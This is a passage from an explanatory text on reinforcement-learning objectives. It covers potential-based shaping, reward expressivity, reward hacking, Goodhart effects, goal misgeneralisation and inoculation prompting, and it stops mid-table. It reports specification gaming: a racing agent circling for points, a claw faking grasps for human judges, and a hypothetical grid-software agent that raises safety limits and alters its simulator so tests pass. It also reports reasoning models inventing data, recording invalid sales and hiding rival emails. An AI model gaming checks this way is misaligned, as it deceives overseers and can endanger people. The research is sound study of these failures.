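Optimal policies are those with the highest expected return, written J(π) for a policy π. A process with finitely many states and actions always has at least one optimal policy and often has several.

An office has four squares, arranged two by two. The robot starts in the bottom-left square holding a wrapper, and the bin is in the top-right square. Each move takes the robot one square horizontally or vertically. Reaching the bin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Every other move gives 0, and γ is 0.9. The robot can go via the top left or the bottom right. Both routes take two moves and have a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so both are optimal, and so is choosing between them by coin toss.

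The robot has two possible moves in each of three squares, so there are eight deterministic policies. Four of them are optimal. The other four move back and forth between the start and a neighbouring square forever and earn nothing. Two of the optimal policies go via the top left and differ only in the bottom-right square, where one would go on to the bin and the other would turn back. Both score 0.9 because the robot never enters that square. The policy that turns back would score lower only if the robot sometimes started there.

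This gap is easy to overlook in a larger system. If an optimal coding agent never deletes the user's files, the formula doesn't constrain what it would do after deleting them.

A constant reward rules out even less behaviour. If every step earns 1 and the process never ends, every policy returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so every policy is optimal. Abel and Herrmann use the simpler case of zero reward, under which any behaviour is optimal, to show that we can't always infer a reward function from behaviour. But a constant reward does affect which policies are optimal when the agent can end the episode. In the four-square office, a reward of 1 per move makes shuttling worth 10 and reaching the bin worth 1.9. With −1 per move, the robot does best to reach the bin as quickly as possible.

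### Different rewards, same optimal policies

Bonuses that engineers add to help an agent learn can change which policy is best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at its goal. The designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move towards the goal now gains 2 points and a move away loses 1, so riding in circles gains points without limit. Researchers in 1998 had a similar problem with a simulated bicycle, which circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

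Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that is always safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The same policies are optimal with or without the bonus, whatever potentials the designer chooses. Suppose the potentials in the four-square office are 1 for the start, 5 for the top left, 2 for the bottom right and 0 for the bin. Moving from the start to the top left now gives a reward of 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5. Moving from there to the bin gives the original reward of 1 plus a bonus of 0.9 × 0 − 5, for a total of −4.

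| What the robot does | Original return | Rewards with the bonus | New return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the bin via the top left | 0.9 | 3.5, then −4 | −0.1 |
| Goes to the bin via the bottom right | 0.9 | 0.8, then −1 | −0.1 |
| Shuttles between the start and the top left | 0 | 3.5, then −4.1, repeated | −1 |

Every return falls by 1, the potential of the starting square. The robot gains γΦ for entering a square and loses Φ for leaving it a step later, and the two cancel after discounting. The bicycle's bonus had no deduction for moving away from the goal.

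Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues showed that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any other change might make a worse policy look best. In a known environment, many more changes are harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out the full set in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For example, a penalty of 1,000 for moving from the top left back to the start would leave the same four policies optimal, because none of them makes that move.

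An imperfect agent's behaviour can reveal more about its reward than a perfect agent's. Suppose the robot sometimes makes mistakes, but makes them less often when they lose more reward. Someone who watched it long enough would notice that it almost never made the move with the fine. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for one standard model of such mistakes, two rewards lead to the same behaviour only if they differ by potentials and by changes that leave each action's average reward the same.

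Q-learning, described earlier, keeps a table of estimated values. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose initial table is based on the potentials makes the same updates as one that receives the bonuses. An engineer can therefore put the same information into the objective, as bonuses, or into the learner, as starting values.

So we can't determine an agent's goal from its reward function, even after perfect training. A reward of 3.5 for entering the top-left square doesn't mean that the robot values being there. One could still argue that the goal is whatever the equivalent rewards have in common. This is reasonable where the rewards differ only by potentials, since they rank every policy in the same order. The argument is weaker where they share only their optimal policies, because they may then rank mistakes in completely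 different orders.

### Goals that a reward can express

The theorem in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives exact conditions for a goal to have a matching reward. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, or between lotteries over histories. A matching reward exists if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms:

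- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same coin toss between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
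- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1.

The first four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic axioms of rational choice, and they guarantee that some numerical value u represents the preference. They also guarantee a reward of a sort, namely the change in u that each step brings about. But calculating that reward may require a memory of the entire history. The fifth axiom makes it possible to calculate the reward from the latest step alone:

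u(step t, then history h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The discount can vary from step to step, and the preference determines what it is.

In this theorem, the reward is unique apart from its scale. Potentials can't be added freely here because the preference must also rank unfinished histories, and adding a potential can change that ranking. The original reward gives 0 both to a robot that has moved only to the top left and to one that has moved only to the bottom right. With the bonus, the first has earned 3.5 and the second 0.8. A designer who ranks every unfinished history can therefore determine the reward much more precisely than an observer who sees only the best behaviour.

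Some ordinary goals violate the axioms. Suppose the office manager wants the robot to collect as many items as possible, with an average of at most one collision per shift. Plan A collects 8 items with one collision, and plan B collects 20 with two, so the manager must choose A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot follows the chosen plan or a slow plan C, which collects 5 items without a collision. The mixture of B and C averages 12.5 items and one collision, which is within the limit, so the manager prefers it to the mixture of A and C, which averages 6.5 items. This reversal violates independence. No fixed penalty per collision can reproduce both choices, because the first requires a penalty worth more than 12 items and the second requires one worth less than 12. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that such limits can also violate continuity.

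*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an even simpler task that no Markov reward can express: always move in the same direction. For example, a robot meets people at two junctions, one after the other, and can pass them on the left or the right. The engineers don't mind which side it chooses, as long as it chooses the same side both times. For left-left and right-right both to be optimal, left and right must be tied as the best action at each junction. But then left-right and right-left are also optimal, which the engineers wanted to rule out.

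The fifth axiom explains the failure. Left is better than right after a first pass on the left, but worse after a first pass on the right. Multiplying a difference by a number from 0 to 1 can shrink it but can't reverse it. The remedy is to include the robot's first choice in the state, so that the reward at the second junction can depend on it.

Abel and colleagues also consider a task that requires a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can enforce this, for the same reason that two of the optimal policies in the four-square office could differ in the bottom right. To test how common it is for a task to have no matching reward, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became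 less alike. When a matching reward does exist, their algorithm finds it efficiently if the designer knows exactly how the environment works. They deliberately did not consider how easily an agent could learn from that reward.

All of this assumes that goals are preferences over what happens. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) distinguishes the five axioms from the assumptions that link rewards to preferences, and suggests studying other versions of those assumptions. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a sense the reward hypothesis wasn't meant to cover. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it does imply that many everyday instructions, such as "be consistent" or "stay within the limit on average", need a richer state or something other than a single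 reward.

### When the reward is slightly wrong

In practice, engineers train on a proxy reward that only approximates what they want, which the mathematical literature calls the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define when such a mismatch can do harm. Two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

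In other words, switching from one policy to the other raises the score on one reward and lowers it on the other.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, the pair of true reward and proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair isn't hackable as long as the robot's policy is deterministic, meaning that it either always cleans a given room or never does.

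Even the safe proxy fails if the robot can randomise. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, and another cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day. The proxy scores the first policy higher, at 0.6 against 0.5, but the second is worth more to the owner, at 1.5 against 0.6. The main theorem generalises this. If the agent can use any policy, including random ones, then two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

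The proof uses the fact that expected return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × discounted visits to (s, a)

A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of its visits, with the rewards as weights. If two sets of weights favour different directions, some small change in the visits will raise one total and lower the other, and a policy that can randomise can make that change. The problem remains even if only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. It can be avoided with a finite set of policies, which always allows some unhackable proxy that doesn't just copy the true ranking. This exception is unlikely to help with a language model, which gives a probability to every token.

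A proxy can be hackable under this definition without causing problems in practice. Skalse and colleagues call the definition arguably too strict, since it counts any reversal between two policies, including pairs that would never be compared in training. They note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, however much the true reward would favour that. Hackable rewards can also share an optimal policy. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 and the proxy values each at 1, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, which is worth more. But a robot with time for all three rooms should clean them all under either reward. The theorem does show that a simplified reward cannot leave out some of what people care about without ranking some pair of policies the wrong way round.

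### Why more training can lower the true score

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) use the weighted sum above to explain when this happens. They plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visits. The possible points form a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward corresponds to an arrow pointing in the direction that raises its score fastest. Their explanation depends on the angle between the proxy's arrow and the true reward's arrow.

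Suppose an office robot divides each hour between collecting wrappers, collecting cans and standing idle. People value an hour of wrappers at 2, an hour of cans at 1 and an idle hour at 0. The bin's sensor detects metal better than paper, so the robot's reward is 1 for an hour of wrappers, 2 for an hour of cans and 0 for an idle hour. The possible ways to divide the hour form a triangle. On that triangle, the arrow showing the direction in which value to people rises fastest is 60° from the arrow showing the direction in which reward rises fastest.

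| Stage of training | Wrappers (hours) | Cans (hours) | Idle (hours) | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| No idle time left | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Highest proxy score | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

At first, the robot raises the proxy fastest by spending idle time on cans, which people also like. It then runs out of idle time, which corresponds to reaching a side of the shape. It can raise the proxy further only by moving along that side, spending time on cans instead of wrappers, which lowers the true score. If the arrows are less than 90° apart and training starts inside the shape, the first stretch always raises the true score. Each time the path reaches a side, it may turn in a direction that lowers the true score, but this is less likely when the arrows are close together.

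Karwowski and colleagues tested how optimising a proxy reward affects the true reward, using many pairs of true and proxy rewards in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated processes. As they optimised the proxy more strongly, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

They also derived a rule for stopping before the true reward falls. An engineer who knows that the arrows are at most θ apart should stop when the proxy gained per unit of movement drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. In the wrapper example, the threshold is 1.22, and the gain per unit is 1.41 until the idle time runs out and 0.71 afterwards, so the rule stops the robot at the peak. In the simulations, the rule prevented every such fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it guards against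 every true reward within the angle, and most of those would have kept rising.

The geometry assumes a finite process and a learner that follows roughly the steepest path. The rule also requires a limit on the angle, which engineers would have to estimate, for example by having experts judge a sample of behaviour. Nobody can draw the shape for a large language model. The account still helps explain how the true score can fall without any deception or tampering by the agent, as it did in the example when the robot ran out of improvements that raised both scores.

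### What log loss fixes

Pretraining uses a different kind of formula, the next-token loss −ln p from the opening section, also called log loss. Suppose that in a certain context the next word is "blue" 70% of the time and "grey" 30% of the time. The table compares the average log loss with the average reward when the model instead samples a word and receives a reward of 1 if it matches the actual next word.

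| Model's probability for "blue" | Average log loss | Average reward for a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.70 |

The average loss equals the unavoidable uncertainty in the text plus a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies, so only those probabilities minimise the loss. Suppose the text has "blue" more often than "grey" in some context. A reward for matching the text is then highest when the model always answers "blue", and that policy has lost the information that "grey" is sometimes right.

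Where two answers earn the same reward, the reward allows any mixture of them, but log loss demands the mixture found in the data. Engineers can remove such ties from reinforcement learning too. A common method subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a strength β. The best policy is then unique, and it gives each response a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^(reward / β)

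If the starting model gives two correct answers probabilities of 9% and 1%, their ratio stays nine to one. The formula now determines their relative probability, but that ratio comes from the starting model.

Log loss, like reward, doesn't measure behaviour in situations that never arise in training. It weights each context by how often it occurs in training, so a context that never occurs adds nothing to the loss, whatever the model predicts there. In pretraining, the text determines which contexts count, regardless of the model's predictions. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions help determine which states it visits, so a change of policy can also change which of its other behaviours affect the score.

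The unique optimum is also defined by the true frequencies, which no developer has. Most long passages appear only once in a finite collection of text. If a passage appears once and is followed by "blue", the training loss is lowest when the model gives "blue" a probability of 1, even if other writers would have chosen "grey". Reaching the lowest possible training loss would therefore mean memorising the training text. Developers want the model to draw on similar passages instead, but the formula doesn't define which passages are similar.

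## How the environment decides what the same objective produces

The same reward can favour tidiness in one room and mess in another. Suppose the office robot earns 1 point for each item it puts in the bin. There are 10 items on the floor, collecting one takes one step, and the shift lasts 100 steps.

If the robot has no way to empty the bin, the best it can do is collect all 10 items for 10 points, and the room ends up clean. If it can tip the bin over in one step, putting everything back on the floor, it can repeat an 11-step round of collecting 10 items and tipping the bin. Nine rounds take 99 steps and earn 90 points, and the last step earns one more. The robot finishes with 91 points and 9 items on the floor.

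No plan beats 91 points. With eight tips the robot can fill the bin only nine times, for 90 points, and with ten tips it has only 90 steps left for collecting. Some other plans tie. For example, a robot that tips the bin after its first item, and after that only when the floor is clear, also earns 91 points but finishes with a clean room. If later points count for slightly less, the messy plan scores higher because each of its tips comes later.

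The engineers could fix the bin to the floor, or they could change the reward. If they subtract a point for each item that leaves the bin, the best score is 10 in both rooms. The robot could still gain points by tearing a newspaper into strips and binning them one at a time. A short trial wouldn't reveal any of this, because in a shift of 10 steps the best plan in either room is to collect everything.

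### Points that come back

In 2016, OpenAI researchers saw something very like the tipping bin when they trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players get points for hitting targets along the course. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that an agent with a high score would finish the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there to keep hitting them. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was about 20% higher than human players'.

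Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, include this among 26 stories of AI systems that surprised researchers. They think the agent probably wouldn't have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had no lagoon. Rewarding a player for collecting items along a path seems a sensible way to make it follow the path, but it stops working if the items reappear. They conclude that designers have to analyse a reward function together with the whole environment. They didn't test this by retraining the boat on another course, but the calculation with the bin shows how much such a change can matter.

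A team working on the strategy game StarCraft II had the same trouble. They rewarded agents for damaging enemy units and their shields. One of the game's races has shields that regenerate, and against those enemies the agents learned to hold off until the shields recovered and then damage them again, although they could have won the fight.

The behaviour an objective produces also depends on what the agent can observe. In a project on the game Pokémon Red, an agent earned rewards for reaching screens unlike any it had seen. This soon got it out of the starting room, but it then stayed in a part of the first town where animated water and flowers kept changing the picture. Dharna and colleagues point out that this exploit needed moving scenery, a reward for novelty and an agent that received raw pixels. An agent that received only a list of the objects on screen would have had no reason to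 stay there. The developer fixed the problem by raising the threshold for what counted as new.

In another case, people judged from video clips whether a robot claw was grasping an object, and their judgements provided the reward. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers kept the human judges and fixed the problem by adding visual cues to the scene that made depth easier to see.

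### A coin at the end of the level

The boat and the claw scored well on the reward used in training. A change of environment can also produce an agent that acts competently but scores badly on that reward, like the game-playing agent mentioned earlier that ran to the right instead of collecting a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained that agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates the levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It earns 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else.

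In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels where the coin was in a random place the agent could reach. It generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, dodging obstacles as well as before. They call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The reward function was exactly what the designers wanted, so this is a failure of inner alignment in the terms used earlier. The agent needn't contain an explicit objective for this to happen.

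Counting the coins would partly hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023), which later repeated the experiment, reports that the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a run to the end often passes through the coin by chance. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in different shares of the training levels. A share of just 2% greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) instead spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

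A little variety in the training environment isn't always enough to change what an agent learns. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. These agents still used the location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

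### Which goals the training levels can tell apart

In a game that gives 10 points for reaching a coin, an agent that goes for coins and one that always goes right earn the same reward on levels with the coin at the far end, but they can earn different rewards when the coin is elsewhere. Suppose that 2% of levels have a randomly placed coin, and that a run to the end hits it 55% of the time. An agent that ignores coins then loses an average of 10 × 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.09 points per level. This loss is small, but nothing offsets it, because the two agents score equally on the other 98% of levels.

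The CoinRun agent could have learned either to go right or to head for the wall at the end of the level. To find out which, the researchers let it pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the agent's critic, which predicted future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and its predictions showed no discernible difference when a coin was visible. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different things from the same reward and levels.

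When the training levels don't separate two goals, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it pursues. In another maze, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in the reward had favoured colour over shape, but the agent usually followed colour, which would be the wrong behaviour for someone who wanted it to collect lines.

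The environment can also lead an agent to pursue a means as if it were an end. In a game with keys and chests, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. The agent's apparent goal of collecting keys had never matched the reward perfectly, even in training, but pursuing it worked well while keys were scarce.

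New situations can help an agent generalise even without new rewards. *CoinRun* also describes an agent that kept learning, without reward information, in test levels where the coin was not at the end of the level. The paper reports that this agent generalised correctly.

 

### Training where the regret is highest

Engineers can move the coin only if they suspect that the agent might have learned a goal other than reaching it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) look for a training method that doesn't require them to guess in advance which wrong goal an agent might learn. Their method uses regret, the difference between a policy's score in a level and the best possible policy's score there.

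Suppose the office robot gets a reward of 1 for putting an item in the bin. In 99 of every 100 training offices the bin is beside the door, and in the other it's under the window. A robot that always goes to the door averages 0.99. Ordinary training raises the average score but rarely reaches the exact maximum, so if it stops within 0.02 of the best average, it may well produce this robot. In a new building where 90% of the bins are under windows, the same robot averages 0.10.

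The paper's first theorem generalises the example. All scores lie between 0 and 1, and:

- α is the share of training levels where pursuing the wrong goal can cost more than C
- β is the share of such levels in use
- ε is how far below the best average training may stop

In the remaining levels, every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one. The theorem shows that if α is no larger than ε, some policy passes training, pursues the wrong goal perfectly in use, and falls short of the best possible average there by more than β × C. How likely training is to find such a policy depends on inductive bias, which the theorem does not account for.

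Minimax regret training adds an adversary that keeps choosing the levels where the current policy has the most regret. Against the robot that goes to doors, it would choose only offices with the bin under the window, where the regret is 1. By the second theorem, a policy that comes within 0.02 of the best possible result against this adversary can have a regret of at most 0.02 in any kind of office, and therefore in any mixture of them. The theorem holds because the policy can see which office it is in, so some policy has no regret in any office.

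An adversary that selected for low scores instead of high regret could pick offices with a locked bin. Every robot scores 0 there, so the one that goes to doors would score as well as any other. Its regret in those offices is also 0, so an adversary that selected for high regret would not favor them.

In experiments on small generated grid worlds, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced goal misgeneralisation. Current regret-based methods were more robust but didn't always prevent it.

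The guarantee assumes that the engineers can generate the revealing levels and that the reward is correct in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. In the room with the tipping bin, a robot that tidies up and stops has a regret of 81 points, so this method would train it to tip the bin.

Regret is also hard to measure because it requires a comparison with the best possible policy, which nobody has. One method, PAIRED, trains a second agent and uses the difference between the two agents' scores as an estimate. Dharna and colleagues describe an attempt to use it on a robotics task where an adversary chose the forces acting on the robot. The adversary appeared to apply stronger forces to the learner and make the task easier for the second agent, which widened the difference in scores without giving the learner useful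 practice. The researchers never fully worked out how the adversary distinguished between the two agents.

### Reasoning models in eight settings

Language models also meet tasks with gaps in their scoring. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings with such gaps and measured how often models used them. The settings cover these tasks:

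- **Data entry.** One of the task files is empty, and the checking program looks only for an answer in the right format. A model games the task if it invents an answer.
- **Programming, in an easy and a hard version.** One of the unit tests expects a wrong output. A model games the task if its code passes every test anyway.
- **Sales.** The valid sales don't add up to the quota. A model games the task if it reaches the quota by recording an invalid one.
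- **Customer service.** The model should give every customer a link for rating it. The measure is how much more often it leaves out the link for hostile customers than for friendly ones.
- **Email.** The measure is how much more often the model hides an email recommending a rival email assistant than one recommending a rival Slack assistant.
- **Multiple choice, in two versions.** The prompt reveals that a wrong answer, or a harmful action, will score highly.

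The leading models tested, all from 2025, gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Rates of gaming were highest on average in the easy programming tasks, the sales task and the multiple-choice questions with a high-scoring wrong answer, but the ranking of settings differed between models.

To see what reinforcement learning contributes, the researchers compared four open models before and after training for reasoning. The rate of specification gaming rose in all four, by 32% to 170%. These increases are relative, so a 170% rise would take a rate from 10% to 27%. The average relative increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

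The training tasks for these models included mathematics and programming problems with automatic checks, which may explain why the coding settings changed most. The models may have learned similar tricks in training, or a general style of reasoning that makes gaming more likely. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the training records of the leading models. Some of the increase also comes from greater competence, because before this training, models often made too little progress on complicated tasks such as data entry to game them.

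Changing the setting also changed how models behaved, even though their weights stayed the same. When the data-entry prompt told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, whose rate fell to 7%. Telling models not to record invalid sales brought gaming in the sales task close to zero. Similar instructions worked less well in the programming tasks. People can write instructions this specific only if they already know about the gap, which is much less likely outside an experiment.

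More reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models with adjustable reasoning gamed tasks more often at the high setting than at the low one, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one task where more reasoning reduced gaming.

### When a bad score becomes a catastrophe

A boat that drives in circles does no harm outside its game. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues tried to prove when a capable agent with a slightly wrong reward would do serious damage. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for keeping outages few and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns triggered by high sensor readings, so the agent raises the limits, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout.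 An unskilled agent would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

The proof in the March 2026 version assumes an extremely competent agent that knows exactly how the environment will respond to every policy and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The reward depends only on outcomes, and the designer has to fix it in advance.

One definition of catastrophe uses two cases in which a robot is built without any knowledge of what people want. A robot controlled by a random, untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but fairly harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function might rearrange the whole world to get the camera images that score best. Under this definition, a result is catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between the values of these two cases.

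Their main theorem gives the least information about people's preferences that a proxy must contain to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ D / p

D is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure discussed earlier with log loss. It typically grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. The other quantity, p, is the highest average chance a capable agent could have of bringing about any one outcome, where the average is over the environments it might be in.

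Dividing by p matters because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely versions of the office, each with its own set of possible outcomes. The proxy has to favour a safe outcome in every version, so the designer needs to convey about 1,000 safe outcomes instead of one.

How alarming this is depends on the numbers. With a threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.001 for the unrelated goal, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a large developer could probably supply. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for the coding agent, where one outcome might take terabytes to describe and the designer might need millions or billions of them. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real system.

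The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Learning that people like a clean office with the lamp on the left would not help the agent judge a clean office with the lamp on the right. A second theorem relaxes this by letting the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. The authors argue that the number of groups needed would still be enormous. Their argument assumes that similar outcomes are possible in the same environments. If one broad group of outcomes were almost always possible, p would be close to 1 and the requirement would shrink to D. Human preferences have a lot of structure that neither theorem uses, so the results are better evidence that the danger is possible than that it is likely.

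A third theorem shows that a less capable agent can do some good with the same poor proxy. Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer provides, some proxy combined with some limit on optimisation gives a better result than acting without information. The limit works like the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point, and the result fits the earlier finding that stopping early can protect the true reward. The paper also suggests updating the proxy while the agent works, but its theorems don't cover this. They also don't directly cover a model that developers train, freeze and then release, because it isn't explicitly maximising the reward while in use.

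Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy later replaced their definition of catastrophe in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). They explain that their reference point had been what happens when a maximally competent agent pursues an unrelated goal, including in an early version of the paper on consequentialist objectives. They now consider this a problem because whether that result is catastrophic depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious.

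The new definition makes no assumption about the agent's competence. Its baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Its orthogonal value is what they would get from a very simple course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as the world being in a random state at every moment. For a number η between 0 and 1, a result is η-catastrophic if its value is at most

η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

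In one small grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a result of 7.0 is about 0.1-catastrophic and a result of 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic. The definition can thus distinguish a robot that knocks over a vase from one that undoes most of what people have built.

The researchers use the building game Minecraft to explain why they don't measure against the worst possible result. If a player has spent years on a city, replacing it with random blocks would be a catastrophe. For a player with a phobia of spiders, a city of giant spider-shaped buildings would be even worse, but an agent would be unlikely to build one unless it were trying to upset the player. The researchers also reject random actions as a baseline. Random actions do little in Minecraft but could be disastrous in some other environments, so an incompetent agent can count as catastrophic under the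 new definition.

The paper on the definition changes what someone has to prove when they claim that competent pursuit of a wrong goal is catastrophic. They now have to show that it would bring the result close to the orthogonal value in the environment in question. That would be hard to show for a robot that can only tip over a bin, and easier for an agent that controls an electricity grid. The paper doesn't prove that any particular agent will cause a catastrophe.

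## How training prompts change what the same reward teaches

The experiments with reasoning models showed that a trained model often stops gaming a task when its prompt forbids it. Prompts used during training can have a longer-lasting effect. Researchers can change only the training instructions, keeping the scoring rule and even the scored responses the same, and get a model that behaves differently even after the instructions are removed.

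### Asking for behaviour nobody wants

Suppose a developer has thousands of worked coding answers, and many of them cheat by hard-coding the result that a unit test expects. The developer wants a model to learn programming from these answers without learning to cheat, but can't afford to correct them all. Two teams proposed a solution in October 2025, called inoculation prompting, which works like this:

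1. The developer writes a short instruction that asks for the cheating, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case".
2. The developer adds the instruction to every training request and leaves the answers alone.
3. The developer finetunes the model with the usual next-token loss.
4. When people use the model, the instruction is absent.

A model trained with an instruction to cheat may well cheat when someone asks it to, but when nobody asks, it cheats less than a model trained on the same answers without the instruction.

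In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the effect with two harmless habits. They finetuned models on simple maths problems with the answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The table shows how one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then answered other questions.

| Instruction during training | Answers in English capitals | Answers in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
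| Be a helpful assistant | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always speak in capitals | 0% | 96% |

The first model learned both habits. Each of the other models mostly showed only the habit that its instruction hadn't mentioned, although the training data contained no English in capitals and no Spanish without them. The result also depended on the test prompt. The 75% figure comes from tests that asked the model to be concise, and it was 35% without that request.

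The same method reduced emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour after narrow finetuning that Zhang and colleagues studied. Tan and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on code with security holes, on answers that game a scoring rule, and on odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. Each dataset led the model to give some misaligned answers to unrelated questions. When the researchers put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example, the rate of misaligned answers fell substantially in all three cases. The models still wrote insecure code without the instruction, so they had learned the narrow behaviour but much less of the broad misbehaviour.

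The wording of the instruction matters. For the insecure code, an instruction that described a habit of making subtle errors worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors failed, as did a meaningless string of characters. The effect doesn't always depend on the instruction's meaning, though. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 developed a stronger preference for owls after training on lists of numbers written by a copy of itself that had been told to love owls. Training with an instruction to hate owls prevented this, but training with an instruction to love birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the model had mainly learned to favour the word "owl".

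### Four sets of flawed examples

In a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can still learn the useful part of flawed examples. They tested four cases, all with small open models.

| Model | Flaw in the examples | Instruction during training | Result without the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
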